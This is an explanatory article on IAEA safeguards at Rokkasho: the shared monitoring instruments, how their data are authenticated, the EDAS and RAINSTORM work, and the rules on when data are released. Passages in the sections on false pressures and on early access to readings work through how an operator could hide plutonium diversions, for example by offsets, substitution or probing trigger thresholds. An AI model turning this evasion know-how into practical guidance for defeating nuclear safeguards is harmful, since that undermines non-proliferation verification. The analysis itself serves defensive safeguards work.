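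The added detectors track an inspection jug from the feeding machine to the bench and back to the laboratory, and record its travel time. At 20 metres a second, a jug covers 200 metres in ten seconds, so a stop long enough for someone to swap the vial should show up as a delay. The detectors also distinguish jugs going to JNFL's laboratory from those going to the inspectors'. ASAS as a whole is meant to show that the vials are intact, that the sample came from the right vessel, and that the pipes still connect each sampling point to the bench JNFL has declared.

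Ehinger and Johnson list ASAS as joint use between the IAEA and the State only, although JNFL owns the network and gives the command that starts each jug moving. This makes sense if the listing refers to the tracking data. JNFL needs to know that jugs are arriving, but its own detectors tell it that. It has no operational need for the inspectors' record of the same journey, which exists to show whether JNFL has interfered.

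Sharing the network also gives the inspectors less flexibility. The network can sample only a limited number of vessels at the same time, and its schedule has to be programmed well in advance. Ehinger and Johnson call this a definite handicap for random sampling at short notice, which works best when the operator cannot predict where the inspectors will look. Inspectors also could not collect enough samples at once to verify the whole inventory once a month, so the IAEA chose to verify the material in process about every ten days, using fewer samples each time. Passage detectors cannot help with the timing problem, because it comes from the design of the network.

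### Plutonium in the gloveboxes

After the output tank, microwave heating turns the solution into MOX powder. Workers cannot easily count or weigh powder spread through a line of gloveboxes, so PIMS estimates the amount from the neutrons that plutonium gives off. It has 142 detectors on the gloveboxes, connected to 30 electronic hubs, and an optical fibre loop carries their data to a computer that timestamps each reading.

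Neutrons from one glovebox can reach the detectors on its neighbours, so a second computer calculates how plutonium and uranium are distributed across the boxes. The calculation uses the proportions of the plutonium isotopes, which emit neutrons at very different rates. These proportions come from analysis of the solution that fed the line. Staff calibrated the system during the test runs by putting known amounts of plutonium into the gloveboxes and adjusting the system to match.

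Inspectors use PIMS to check the material in process each month and to track the powder between checks. At the yearly stocktaking, they also use it to measure how much powder remains after cleaning. Tamura and Sampei report in *An improvement of maintainability and reliability for Safeguards equipment in RRP* that JNFL uses the same system for its own material accounting. The company clearly needs the readings too, and a second set of 142 detectors would have been hard to justify.

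But sharing also weakens the check most here, because a calibration error would affect both JNFL's declaration and the inspectors' check. The inspectors can limit the damage because the gloveboxes lie between two systems that JNFL does not share. SMMS-1 measures the volume in the output tank, and iPCAS measures the powder leaving the line in canisters. Plutonium that went in and did not come out should still be in the gloveboxes, in the temporary store or in waste. At full capacity, though, about 530 kilograms of plutonium would pass through each month, and a 1 per cent error at either end would be more than 5 kilograms. This comparison could therefore expose a large error in PIMS, but probably not a small one.

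The temporary powder store has a separate system, TCVS, which JNFL does not share. It has 18 neutron detectors per production line, placed on both sides of the storage pits, and calculates how much plutonium each pit contains. JNFL supplies the isotopic composition, which inspectors later check against samples of the feed solution. JNFL must also need to know what is in the store to run the plant, so it is hard to explain why it does not share TCVS. Perhaps it can keep track of the containers it puts there instead.

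PIMS has aged during the wait for the plant to open. Tamura and Sampei, who worked at JNFL, reported in 2018 that the company had imported the hubs in 2000 and that spare parts were no longer made. They warned that a fault could seriously affect both the accounting and the verification, and that finding a failed component took a long time. JNFL planned to install a new hub that could diagnose its own faults, working with the IAEA and JSGO and finishing in 2020. It is unclear whether JNFL met that date.

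### One canister from filling to storage

Each canister of finished MOX powder holds three cans, and the inspectors' instruments monitor it from before it is filled until it is in the store. Ehinger and Johnson describe the instruments at each step as shared by the IAEA and the State, but not by JNFL.

The empty canister first goes to iPCAS, a large shielded enclosure into which canisters are lowered from the top. A load cell weighs it and a camera reads its identification number. The canister then moves to a glovebox, where the plant loads the three filled cans, and returns to iPCAS for a second weighing. The difference between the two weights is the weight of the filled cans. The load cell is accurate to better than 0.042 per cent, or 42 grams on a load of 100 kilograms.

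iPCAS measures the canister's plutonium while the canister is in the enclosure. Some plutonium isotopes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once. Two rings of detectors around the canister count neutrons that arrive almost together, which helps to separate these events from stray neutrons. Moisture in the powder slows neutrons and could distort the result, so the rings contain different amounts of neutron-slowing material, and the difference between their counts provides a correction.

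iPCAS uses isotopic proportions from JNFL's laboratory to convert the neutron count into a quantity of plutonium. The measurement is meant to check JNFL, and false proportions would produce a false quantity, so three gamma-ray detectors, one facing each can, measure the proportions separately. Both inspectorates can use the detectors' results to test JNFL's figures, but the signal is not shared with JNFL.

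The canister then goes to the store along one of two routes. Neutron counters along the corridors register its passage, and eight cameras cover the transfer carts. Fujimaki's Japanese name for the system refers to the direction of movement, which the order of the signals would show. The counters can detect a passing neutron source but cannot repeat the precise measurement made in iPCAS, so confidence in the canister's contents depends on nobody having had an opportunity to swap or open it since that measurement.

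At the store, neutron counters monitor the entrance hatch, the unloading position and the staff door. The back door has a metal seal. A switch on the rail or hatch triggers a camera that records each canister's number as it arrives, and two more cameras cover the storage pits. The two pit cameras form one layer of surveillance, and the counters, seal and arrival camera form the other. If both layers remain intact, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement and reduce or skip remeasurement at the monthly and yearly checks.

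JNFL moves the canisters and keeps its own accounts of them, so it knows where they are without the inspectors' signals. It does not have the inspectors' estimate of how much plutonium each canister contains. This is the strongest support for the idea that the operator is kept out of the most important measurements.

The procedure for uranium is simpler. An inspector sets up portable IAEA equipment, chooses bottles at random from the store and notifies JNFL through the State inspector. JNFL provides a rack and puts each bottle into position, and the inspector weighs the bottle and measures its enrichment. This is the only system on the list that the IAEA does not share, and there is less reason to share equipment that inspectors can set up and remove.

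### Waste, where the pattern breaks down

Three of the five systems that JNFL shares measure waste. JNFL does not need them to run the chemical process, but it must declare how much nuclear material goes into its waste.

Several of these systems measure plutonium indirectly by counting neutrons from curium-244, which builds up in fuel inside a reactor and emits far more neutrons per gram than plutonium does. Multiplying the amount of curium by a known ratio of plutonium to curium gives the amount of plutonium, so a ratio that is 10 per cent too low makes the result 10 per cent too low. For hulls and glass waste, the ratio comes from analysis at the joint laboratory. For WCAS-A, JNFL provides the ratios, based on the building the waste came from. Ehinger and Johnson describe a continuing dispute, dating from the Tokai plant, over whether the ratio in dissolved fuel also holds for the undissolved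 bits stuck to the hulls.

JNFL is not involved in the system for glass waste. One probable reason is that safeguards end once the IAEA accepts that the plutonium in the glass is practically irretrievable, so an error could permanently remove material from inspection. Detectors sensitive to slow and fast neutrons are used to check that the canister contains glass rather than a solution, which would slow more of the neutrons. Other instruments along the route to and from the measurement are used to check that JNFL does not present the same canister twice.

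The two descriptions of the hulls system differ. Ehinger and Johnson say that it uses neutron counters independent of the operator, alongside a JNFL system that uses a different method. Fujimaki says that JNFL gave the inspectors part of its own set of detectors. Both could be right if JNFL supplied the detectors and the inspectors operate them separately. Fujimaki's version better explains why JNFL is one of the sharing parties, since it would have little reason to be one if the system were fully independent.

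With WCAS-B, JNFL measures the crates and gives the inspector a list of results, and the inspector then remeasures a random selection. JNFL's declaration and the inspectors' check therefore rely on the same kind of measurement on shared equipment. This suggests that JNFL tends to share an inspection instrument when the instrument also produces figures for JNFL's own operations or accounts, which explains the sharing column better than process need does. The explanation fits SMMS-2, PIMS and WCAS-B, and the hulls system if Fujimaki is right. It is less clear whether it fits WCAS-A.

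JNFL measures waste drums from the powder area with its own Waste Drum Assay System, which inspectors were originally going to share. Fujimaki still included it in the inspection equipment in 2006. By 2009 the parties had dropped the idea because of the cost of authenticating the system, and inspectors were checking a random selection of drums with a portable gamma-ray detector instead. Tomikawa (2016), in *Experiences of Safeguards Technology Development in JAEA*, again named the drum system among Rokkasho equipment that had benefited from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's earlier work. JNFL would have kept using the system for its own declarations either way, so this mention does not show that inspectors had begun to share it.

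## How shared data are authenticated

The IAEA designs the protection of shared instruments against attack by a national government, which Tolk and Zendel call the "National Level Threat". They assume that this adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on. Its experts in cryptography and computer intrusion may know of undisclosed software flaws, and its factories can make an exact replacement for a housing damaged in a break-in. It can reach everything outside the sealed housings, including the cables, and has plenty of time at the site.

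An adversary could carry out some attacks without touching the instrument. It could put shielding or a radioactive source near a detector, and it can build complex sources to deceive one. It could also use stray electromagnetic emissions from the electronics to tell when a triggered measurement is under way.

At Rokkasho, a design that meets this standard must account for possible collusion between the Japanese government and JNFL. Tolk and Zendel say that people often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment. Without adequate protection, they write, the only valid answer is "I don't know", because a successful attack would leave no trace. Johnson and Ehinger want data from unattended instruments to be as trustworthy as banks and intelligence services expect their own sensitive information to be.

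Since the adversary knows the instrument's design, the IAEA cannot rely on keeping it secret. Besides authenticating the data, the IAEA needs to be assured that nobody has altered or replaced the instrument, which is called equipment authentication. It needs both because an adversary could otherwise send correctly signed data from a substituted sensor or alter a genuine sensor's readings in transit.

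### One reading, from tank to inspector

In SMMS-2, the inspectors also use JNFL's own pressure gauges, and the system's layout shows where protection is needed. Ehinger and Johnson describe this layout and list methods for protecting shared instruments, but they do not say which methods apply to which instruments. The steps below therefore combine that layout with the IAEA's general rules.

1. A gauge turns the air pressure in a dip tube into an electrical signal. Tamper-indicating enclosures should cover the gauge and its cable. For a cable, this can mean running it through a protective pipe called safeguards conduit.
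2. The signal splits. One branch goes to JNFL's control system and the other to an inspectors' cabinet in the same building.
3. Electronics inside the sealed cabinet convert the signal into a number and attach the time and the gauge's identity.
4. A processor in the same cabinet computes a short digest of this record, called a hash, and signs it.
5. The signed record travels over the plant's cables to the inspectors' computer, encrypted if other parties should not read it.
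6. The inspectors' computer checks the signature and stores the record.

The third and fourth steps belong in one enclosure because an adversary can reach any wire outside it. If the number left the enclosure unsigned, someone could replace it, and the false number would then receive a valid signature. Tolk and Zendel's rule is that data must be authenticated before an adversary has any chance to modify them.

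The first step is the hardest to protect at Rokkasho. A change to the gauge, or to the cable before the split, affects the inspectors' copy and JNFL's equally, so comparing them would not reveal it. A break-in at the cabinet affects only the inspectors' copy, so comparing it with JNFL's reading could still expose the break-in.

An enclosure must show whether someone has been inside, but it need not keep them out. This works only if inspectors can tell the original enclosure from a copy. If an adversary can make exact counterfeits, inspectors need to have recorded identifying features in advance, such as the unique marks on a seal. They must also check the enclosure in person, and if they find it broken three months after the last check, all the data from that period become suspect. Tolk and Zendel therefore want equipment to monitor itself for tampering where possible, and to stay sealed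 whenever an adversary could get at it, which presumably includes time in storage. Where a housing is impractical, cameras or sensors for motion, heat or radiation can monitor the equipment instead.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody should be able to construct a second set of data with the same hash, so if the hash is protected from tampering, changes to the data can be detected.

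The signature ties the hash to one device. The device creates signatures with a private key that never leaves it. It also holds a matching public key, which can only check signatures and which the IAEA can distribute freely.

An example with small numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the hash of a reading is 4. To sign the reading, the device raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. It sends the reading with the signature 16. The inspectors' computer raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. It also hashes the reading and gets 4, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the reading in transit, its hash might be 9, which would not match. To forge a signature for the changed reading, the attacker would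 need the private key.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the private key, 7, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the key can be calculated from those factors. Real keys of this type, known as RSA, use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor in a useful time with ordinary computers. Other schemes rely on different mathematics and need shorter keys.

Older systems often gave the sender and receiver the same secret key. This is poorly suited to joint use because anyone who can check a message can also forge one. With public keys, the IAEA could let JSGO check every reading without enabling it to forge any.

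The device has to sign the time, and ideally a running count, along with each reading, because a signature alone does not show that the reading is new. Otherwise, someone could record a quiet day's signed readings and play them back during a theft, and every signature would still be valid. An adversary might then want to attack the device's clock.

Ehinger and Johnson's list of methods includes two terms for how the protected data travel, "sign and forward" and IPsec. They do not define "sign and forward", but it probably means that a device signs each record where it originates and passes it on with the signature attached. Every later computer can then check the signature, even years afterwards. IPsec is a set of internet standards that protects traffic between two machines. The machines prove their identities to each other and agree on temporary secret keys, which they use to add a check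 value to each packet of data and usually to encrypt it. The receiving machine removes this protection and passes on the plain data. IPsec therefore protects a reading only in transit. If someone broke into the receiving computer and altered the stored copy, a signature would expose the change.

Encryption provides secrecy, which signatures do not. Anyone with access to the cable can read a signed but unencrypted measurement, and Tolk and Zendel count all such data as already shared with the partner. This matters because the IAEA normally withholds its measurements until the operator has made its declaration. Even with encryption, an eavesdropper can see that the device is sending messages.

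Coram, Hymel and colleagues identify key management as a separate difficulty in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*. If an adversary swaps a gauge's electronics for a copy with a different private key, and also gets the matching public key onto the inspectors' list, every false reading will pass the check. The inspectors therefore need a trustworthy record of which public key belongs to which device, and they have to update it whenever a repair changes the hardware. If a private key leaks, they can no longer trust anything signed with it after the leak, and they may not know when the leak happened.

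### What a signature cannot detect

A signature protects a reading only from the moment of signing. If the pressure in the tube is false, the device will sign the false value as it would a true one. This can happen without any cheating, for example when air collected under the sheaths in Rokkasho's input tank. Signatures on the gauge's readings would all have been valid, but the volumes would still have been wrong.

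Inspectors can catch some false pressures by comparing tanks. In an invented example, a solution has a density of 1,400 kilograms per cubic metre, so each metre of depth adds 1,400 × 9.81 = 13,734 pascals (density times gravity) to the pressure in a dip tube. Both tanks have straight sides, and the sending tank has a cross-section of 4 square metres and the receiving tank 5. The operator declares a transfer of 4 cubic metres, but someone diverts 150 litres through a hidden pipe on the way.

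| Tank | Before | After | Volume moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | 34,335 Pa (2.50 m) | 20,601 Pa (1.50 m) | 4.00 m³ out |
| Receiver, nothing diverted | 6,867 Pa (0.50 m) | 17,854 Pa (1.30 m) | 4.00 m³ in |
| Receiver, 150 litres diverted | 6,867 Pa (0.50 m) | 17,442 Pa (1.27 m) | 3.85 m³ in |

The receiver's pressure is 412 pascals too low, about the pressure under 4 centimetres of water. The inspectors' software compares the two volumes and finds 150 litres missing. At 2 grams of plutonium per litre, those 150 litres would contain 300 grams, so a thief would need 27 such diversions to collect a significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

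To hide the loss, the thief could raise the pressure in the receiver's tubes by 412 pascals, perhaps by partly blocking the air flow. The pressure would have to rise by the same amount in both tubes, because the system calculates density from the difference between them. Suppose the tube ends are 30 centimetres apart and the thief raises the pressure only in the deeper one. The calculated density rises to 1,540 kilograms per cubic metre, and the calculated level drops to 1.18 metres. The receiver then seems to have gained only 3.4 cubic metres, so the loss looks four times as large as it is.

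Even then, the receiving tank appears to hold 150 litres that are not there. When the plant empties it, either the next tank will receive too little or the gauge will show liquid in an empty tank. The thief must either maintain the false pressure indefinitely or falsify the readings from each later tank until the solution reaches an evaporator or an extractor, where volumes change and a simple comparison of them no longer works.

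Several kinds of falsification would survive the comparison:

- **A constant offset.** If someone steals 150 litres from the sender before the transfer and permanently raises its pressure reading by 515 pascals to match, the readings before and after the transfer are wrong by the same amount. The volume moved is still correct, and both tanks agree. The theft would show only when the tank was empty or when inspectors tested the gauge.
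- **A small loss.** If each gauge measures the 4 cubic metres to within 0.5 per cent, or 20 litres, the difference between them is uncertain by about 28 litres. A gap of 150 litres stands out, but one of 40 litres probably does not. A hundred such losses would yield 8 kilograms of plutonium.
- **A substitution.** The thief could replace the stolen solution with the same volume of uranium solution of the same density. Every pressure would be right, but the plutonium concentration would be nearly 4 per cent too low.

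Small losses are easier to detect over many transfers. After 100 transfers, the missing volume adds up to 4,000 litres, while random errors would add up to only about 280. But if a poorly calibrated gauge always reads 1 per cent low, the record looks the same as a steady theft of 40 litres per transfer. Inspectors would have to find out which it was, and an operator could honestly blame the calibration for years.

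Pressure gauges cannot detect substitution, but Johnson and Ehinger describe another comparison used at Rokkasho, called flow sheet verification. The operator declares how a particular element should move through the process, including the waste streams, and inspectors check whether it does. In 2010 the method covered only neptunium, but Johnson and Ehinger thought it could be extended to other elements. Anyone who changed the chemistry to divert plutonium might also have to explain where the neptunium went.

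All these comparisons are more valuable when an attacker has to falsify more separate things at once, so even the unauthenticated strip charts at Karlsruhe were worth having. Ehinger and Johnson consider Karlsruhe more transparent than some newer plants, partly because inspectors could see at a glance from the charts what the process was doing. Signing data at each gauge gives a computerised plant some of the same protection, because an attacker must then break into many enclosures or interfere with many tubes.

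### Checks that need an inspector on the spot

Ehinger and Johnson also list procedures that inspectors can use to test equipment and data directly. Several address weaknesses that cryptography leaves open.

Portable cable testers can show whether someone has cut, spliced or added to a cable. An optical time domain reflectometer tests optical fibre by sending a pulse of light down it and timing the reflections. Light travels about 200 metres through fibre in a microsecond, so an echo from a splice 100 metres away returns after one microsecond. Inspectors can compare the pattern of echoes with the one they recorded at installation. The test would not find a device that reads emissions from nearby equipment, because such a device does not physically change the line.

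An inspector can use a portable pressure gauge to take an independent reading on the same tube as the installed gauge. This would expose an installed gauge that had drifted or been altered. It would not expose a false pressure inside the tube, because both gauges would read it.

Inspectors can test a radiation detector with a radioactive source or a container of known material that they keep under seal. They place it in front of the detector and compare the count with the expected one. Without the seal, an operator could swap the source and make a faulty detector appear to work. A correct count shows only that the detector worked during the test. Someone could still bring in shielding or an extra source a week later, so inspectors need to monitor the area between tests with cameras or other detectors.

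Short-notice random samples are the main defence against substitution, because a laboratory measures the plutonium itself. In the example above, a good laboratory should be able to detect the drop from 2 grams per litre to about 1.93, provided the sample really came from the tank in question. The weak point at Rokkasho is the sampling network's advance schedule, which would give JNFL time to make sure a tank's contents were correct on the day of sampling.

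Inspectors can also make unannounced visits to observe an operation or take a measurement. An operator feeding false signals to the instruments then also has to make the plant look consistent with those signals. These visits require inspectors near the plant, which limits how far unattended equipment can replace them. Johnson and Ehinger describe continuous monitoring as the "center piece" of safeguards at Rokkasho, but Ehinger and Johnson call knowledgeable, well-trained inspectors at the plant the most valuable resource. Even with continuous monitoring, inspectors are needed because only someone at the plant can check whether the instruments are measuring what they appear to measure.

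### Copying an operator's data stream at Springfields

Most shared systems at Rokkasho originally had little or no authentication, and adding it later raised their cost considerably. The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), which Sandia developed with Euratom, is a cheaper approach for equipment that an operator already has. It is a small junction box that fits into the cable between the operator's instrument and computer. It copies the data stream, then signs and encrypts the copy before sending it to the inspectors.

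Operators had to be sure that the box could not disturb their equipment. Early versions used simple splitters on the signal line, according to *AS41* (Thomas and Hymel, 2016). In the later design, the operator's signal wires run straight through the box. The copying circuit connects to them through a resistor, so a fault in the box should not affect the original signal. An isolator then lets data travel only towards the inspectors, so their side cannot send anything into the plant, by accident or on purpose.

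According to *EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016), the EDAS box collects the copied bytes until a timer runs out or the packet reaches a set size. It adds the start and stop times, the input port and its own identity, then signs and encrypts the packet. The signature takes about 5 milliseconds. The box does not interpret the data, so inspectors need separate information about what the bytes mean.

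The field trial at the Springfields fuel site ran from March to November 2015. The team put boxes on the lines from a barcode scanner and a weighing scale at a gate through which cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) reports that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighings, all of which matched the operator's own record. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with its work.

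The trial also showed how copied data streams can support each other. A barcode identifies a cylinder and a weighing gives its weight, so inspectors can learn much more about what passed through the gate by using both. There were 35 more barcode events than weighings. Repeated scans may explain the difference, but in a real inspection someone would have to check the cause.

These results show that EDAS copies accurately under working conditions. They do not show that it would withstand the IAEA's assumed adversary, and the faults that Hymel and Thomas list suggest that this version would not have:

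- The clock reset whenever the box lost power, so anyone who could interrupt the supply could disrupt the timestamps.
- The box could not tell if someone had disconnected the operator's cable.
- It could not detect data on the spare wires in the cable. An operator could in principle have sent genuine readings along those wires and false ones along the monitored line.
- It needed a tamper-indicating enclosure to protect its cryptographic keys, without which a thief could forge the inspectors' data.

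Sandia addressed all four in the next version. It has a battery-backed clock accurate to five parts per million, or about two and a half minutes a year. It reports disconnected cables and activity on unused wires, and sends a regular "heartbeat" message to show that it is working. If someone opens the housing, or if the voltage or temperature moves outside set limits, a circuit destroys the private key within about 50 microseconds, so the device can no longer sign anything. This is stronger protection than a seal, which only leaves evidence for the next inspector.

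The operator can still cut off the inspectors' copy of the data because, as Thomas and Hymel mention, the design lets the operator bypass the box manually. A bypass is reasonable for a plant that cannot stop whenever a box fails, and the disconnection alarm in the newer version should reveal its use. But inspectors would have no data until someone reconnected the box.

A larger limitation is that EDAS starts with the instrument's digital output. If someone presses on a scale or reprograms it, EDAS will sign the false weight. Thomas (2016), in *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*, therefore presents it as a complement to the inspectors' own instruments. He also suggests using it to monitor the configuration ports of safeguards equipment, where it could record attempts to change the settings or built-in software. In December 2016 Sandia was still discussing a commercial version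 with vendors. Finch and colleagues' 2019 review of shared equipment named only one field test, at Springfields.

### RAINSTORM and later work

EDAS handles one operator's data line at a time. The IAEA also has to collect data from many kinds of instruments around the world, and it has monitored some of them remotely since 1997. In 2012 it began writing common requirements, called Real-time And INtegrated STream-Oriented Remote Monitoring (RAINSTORM). It published them in 2013 for all new safeguards instruments capable of remote monitoring.

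*Evolution of RAINSTORM* (Brunhuber and Morgan, 2014) explains why instruments deliver their data through HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use to fetch pages. HTTP is simple and widely understood, and it lets a computer request only part of a file. If a connection fails during a transfer, the IAEA's computer can request just the missing part. For security, RAINSTORM uses public keys and an infrastructure for managing them, which Brunhuber and Morgan consider far superior to keys shared in advance. A separate hardware token stores each instrument's private key and does the calculations that need it. This protects the key better than storing it in the instrument's ordinary memory, and it allows the instrument to use a less powerful processor.

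The IAEA also released sample software under an open licence. This weakens security little, because the system is designed on the assumption that an adversary knows everything except the keys, and it makes it easier for different manufacturers to build compatible instruments. By 2014 the compliant instruments in development or field testing included electronic seals, an enrichment monitor and a laser system for checking containers, and the IAEA's new surveillance cameras were compatible. Most of the systems at Rokkasho are older than RAINSTORM, so the requirements would presumably take effect there only as JNFL and the inspectorates replace equipment.

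*Rainbox Data Security Device* (Khalsa, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reports that building security functions directly into instruments "may not always be desirable", and that the IAEA increasingly buys ordinary commercial instruments, which usually lack such functions. The Rainbox is a separate device, made from standard hardware, that sits between one or more instruments and the network. It collects their data, signs or encrypts them, or both, and holds them for the IAEA's headquarters to retrieve. The US government paid for its development. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* lists remote data transmission and processing among 26 plans that needed support from outside its regular budget.

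A separate box makes it easier to update the security without redesigning the instrument, but it signs the data farther from the sensor. The cable between the instrument and the box is exposed unless both are in the same sealed enclosure or the cable has its own protection. Rainbox runs alongside other security layers that the IAEA has used for more than two decades, including virtual private networks, which are encrypted links between sites. These layers protect the data after they leave the box, but do not help if someone has altered the instrument.

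Researchers are still developing ways to detect tampering with sensor systems. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory page, lists a December 2025 paper on detecting tampered sensor systems and a January 2026 paper on gamma-ray detectors, both of which use differential fuzz testing. This method generally involves feeding two devices the same large set of unusual inputs and comparing their responses. Differences could reveal altered software without anyone having to open the device. The method would suit joint use well, since an inspector could compare a shared detector with a trusted one. However, an adversary with a copy of the equipment could design a change that responds only to one secret signal, and random inputs might never include that signal.

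## Who sees the data, and how conclusions stay independent

Authentication assures inspectors that a reading is genuine, but a genuine reading can still help someone cheat if they see it early enough. Tolk and Zendel write that the IAEA's general policy is to avoid sharing data, but they concede that almost every joint use arrangement involves some sharing. Much of the protection therefore comes from controlling when a partner gets the data.

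### Declare first, compare afterwards

Ehinger and Johnson state that neither JNFL nor the Japanese government should normally receive the IAEA's verification data at Rokkasho until the IAEA has JNFL's declaration. Otherwise JNFL could adjust the declaration to match the data. Unencrypted data outside a sealed enclosure already count as shared, so sending a signed but readable measurement over a plant cable breaks this rule even if nobody taps the cable.

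JNFL already knows how much plutonium a canister holds, because it filled the canister and measured the contents itself. It does not know the inspectors' error on that particular measurement. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences between their reading and the operator's figure, so an operator who knew the direction and size of the error would know exactly how far it could misstate the amount and stay within the tolerance.

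### What an early look is worth

The figures in this example are invented. A canister holds 16 kilograms of plutonium. The inspectors' measurement has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 0.16 kilograms, so about two readings in three fall within 0.16 kilograms of the true amount. The inspectors raise an alarm if the declaration differs from their reading by more than three standard deviations, or 0.48 kilograms. An operator that always declared the exact amount would still set off this alarm about once in 370 canisters.

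Suppose the operator diverts 0.48 kilograms on the way to the canister and declares 16.48 kilograms when only 16 remain. If the operator has not seen the inspectors' reading, the chance of an alarm is one half, because the reading is as likely to fall below 16 kilograms as above it. Diverting the same amount from each of 17 canisters would yield 8.16 kilograms, slightly more than a significant quantity, but the chance of avoiding an alarm on all 17 is 1 in 131,072.

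If the operator sees each reading before it declares, it can declare 0.47 kilograms more than the reading each time without raising an alarm. For example, it would declare 16.37 kilograms for a reading of 15.90, and 16.57 for a reading of 16.10. Since the readings are right on average, the operator hides an average of 0.47 kilograms per canister, or about 8 kilograms after 17 canisters. It can hide only a little less when a reading is low, and it can make up the shortfall on a later canister.

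Inspectors would notice 17 differences of almost the same size, all in the same direction. They can also test the sum of the differences. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum over 17 canisters is 0.16 × √17, or 0.66 kilograms, and three standard deviations are 1.98 kilograms. This test limits the operator to hiding about 2 kilograms across the 17 canisters, an average of about 0.12 kilograms in each. The operator can vary the amounts so that the differences look like random measurement error.

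The cumulative test limits a blind operator too, and more tightly. The operator has to stay 1.645 standard deviations below the limit to keep the risk of an alarm to 5 per cent.

| Canisters tested together | Most an operator can hide after seeing the readings, at no risk | Most it can hide blind, at a 5 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 kg | 0.22 kg |
| 17 | 1.98 kg | 0.89 kg |
| 400 | 9.60 kg | 4.34 kg |

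An early look therefore always lets the operator hide about 2.2 times as much, and also removes the risk. The last row is roughly a year's output at full capacity, if each canister held 16 kilograms. An operator could hide more than a significant quantity in that time, so the cumulative test makes the release rule less critical but cannot replace it. The table also overstates how well the inspectors can detect missing material, because it ignores calibration errors, which shift every reading in the same direction and do not cancel. With a calibration uncertainty of half a per cent, the inspectors would have to raise the limit for 17 canisters from 1.98 to about 4.5 kilograms.

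The rule also guards against honest mistakes. If JNFL saw the inspectors' readings and adjusted its own figures towards them in good faith, the differences would shrink, and a faulty JNFL instrument could go unnoticed for years.

### Keeping to the rule in a shared plant

Ehinger and Johnson list delayed access to data for the operator and the State among the software protections for shared instruments, but do not specify which instruments use it. A similar protection has to apply to iPCAS, the canister measurement system that the two inspectorates share, or the Japanese side would have the readings before the declaration. The delay also has to cover the raw neutron counts, because JNFL supplies the isotopic proportions used to convert them into a quantity of plutonium and could do the conversion itself.

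The rule puts pressure on JNFL's accountants to work quickly, because a slow declaration delays the comparison and the IAEA has only a month to detect a loss of separated plutonium. Ehinger and Johnson want the operator to be able to declare its inventory almost immediately, at any time, even if it has to use process control data. Such data are rougher than laboratory results, so JNFL would presumably correct some of the figures later. A correction made after the IAEA has released its readings deserves more suspicion than the original figure, because by then JNFL knows what figure would match them.

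Japan uses the same idea elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulation Authority says it passes "mailbox" data from uranium fuel factories and plutonium facilities to the IAEA for short-notice inspections. In a mailbox system, the operator regularly files its figures electronically, which commits it to them before it learns whether an inspector is coming.

The rule cannot protect an instrument whose signal JNFL already has. For the 80 vessels monitored by SMMS-2, the inspectors receive a copy of JNFL's own readings, so JNFL knows what they will see before it declares anything. The same problem affects PIMS, which measures powder in the gloveboxes, and perhaps the waste systems that JNFL shares. For these systems, the inspectors depend on comparisons with instruments that JNFL cannot read, chiefly SMMS-1 and iPCAS. If JNFL gained early access to those two, it could prepare a consistent set of false figures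 for the whole process line.

### Leaks that involve no measurement

A partner that receives an instrument's state-of-health data can tell when the IAEA is unable to monitor with it, even if the partner sees none of the readings.

Suppose two independent cameras cover the same door, and each is out of action 1 per cent of the time. A thief who picks a moment at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding both cameras down. Over a year, both will be down for about 53 minutes in total. A thief with access to the state-of-health data can wait for one of those gaps, so the second camera delays the theft but may not prevent it.

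Tolk and Zendel consider this leak especially problematic with seals. They do not explain why, but a seal is useful only because it records openings. A partner who knew an electronic seal had stopped recording could open and reclose the container, and the log would show only a fault.

The IAEA also needs these data to be detailed. Rokkasho is remote, so Ehinger and Johnson want instruments to report enough about their own faults for technicians in Vienna to talk an inspector through a repair, with spare modules kept at the plant. A partner could learn more from a more detailed report, which is a reason to encrypt it and send it only to the IAEA. Even with encryption, JNFL might notice that messages had stopped or that an inspector had arrived with a spare part. After a failure, the IAEA therefore has to assume that the partner knew about it and check the material again.

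An operator who can see trigger signals can learn a different kind of information, the threshold at which an instrument responds. Suppose a sensor switches on a camera when something moves faster than a certain speed. The operator pushes a trolley past at 64 centimetres a second, and the signal appears. At 32 it doesn't, so the threshold must lie between the two, and the operator tries 48. Each trial halves the remaining range, so if the operator started with a range of 0 to 128 centimetres a second, seven trials would locate the threshold to within one centimetre a second. To anyone watching, the trials would look like ordinary work. An operator could use the same method to find out how much shielding would get plutonium past a radiation monitor.

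To disguise the trigger signal, as Tolk and Zendel recommend, the sensor could send encrypted messages of equal length at fixed intervals, whether or not anything had moved. This would hide the trigger on the cable, but the sound or sight of the camera starting up, or stray emissions from its electronics, could still reveal it. Disguising the signal therefore makes the trials harder but doesn't rule them out.

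### What makes a conclusion independent

An independent conclusion would hold even if Japan and JNFL had both tried to mislead the inspectors. At Rokkasho, where the IAEA shares most of its instruments with Japan, independence depends on several conditions.

Ehinger and Johnson want third parties to test all the systems for vulnerabilities, including those that only the IAEA uses, so that "each user can reach independent conclusions". "Each user" includes the Japanese inspectorate. Japan needs to know that JNFL has not deceived it, and it would be in a weak position if the only assurance came from the IAEA.

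**The IAEA controls the equipment and the software** through the seals and patches described earlier. Ehinger and Johnson also recommend that the inspectors' data system have no physical connection to the plant's operating systems. Their stated reason is to avoid interfering with production, but the separation also denies JNFL a route into the inspectors' database.

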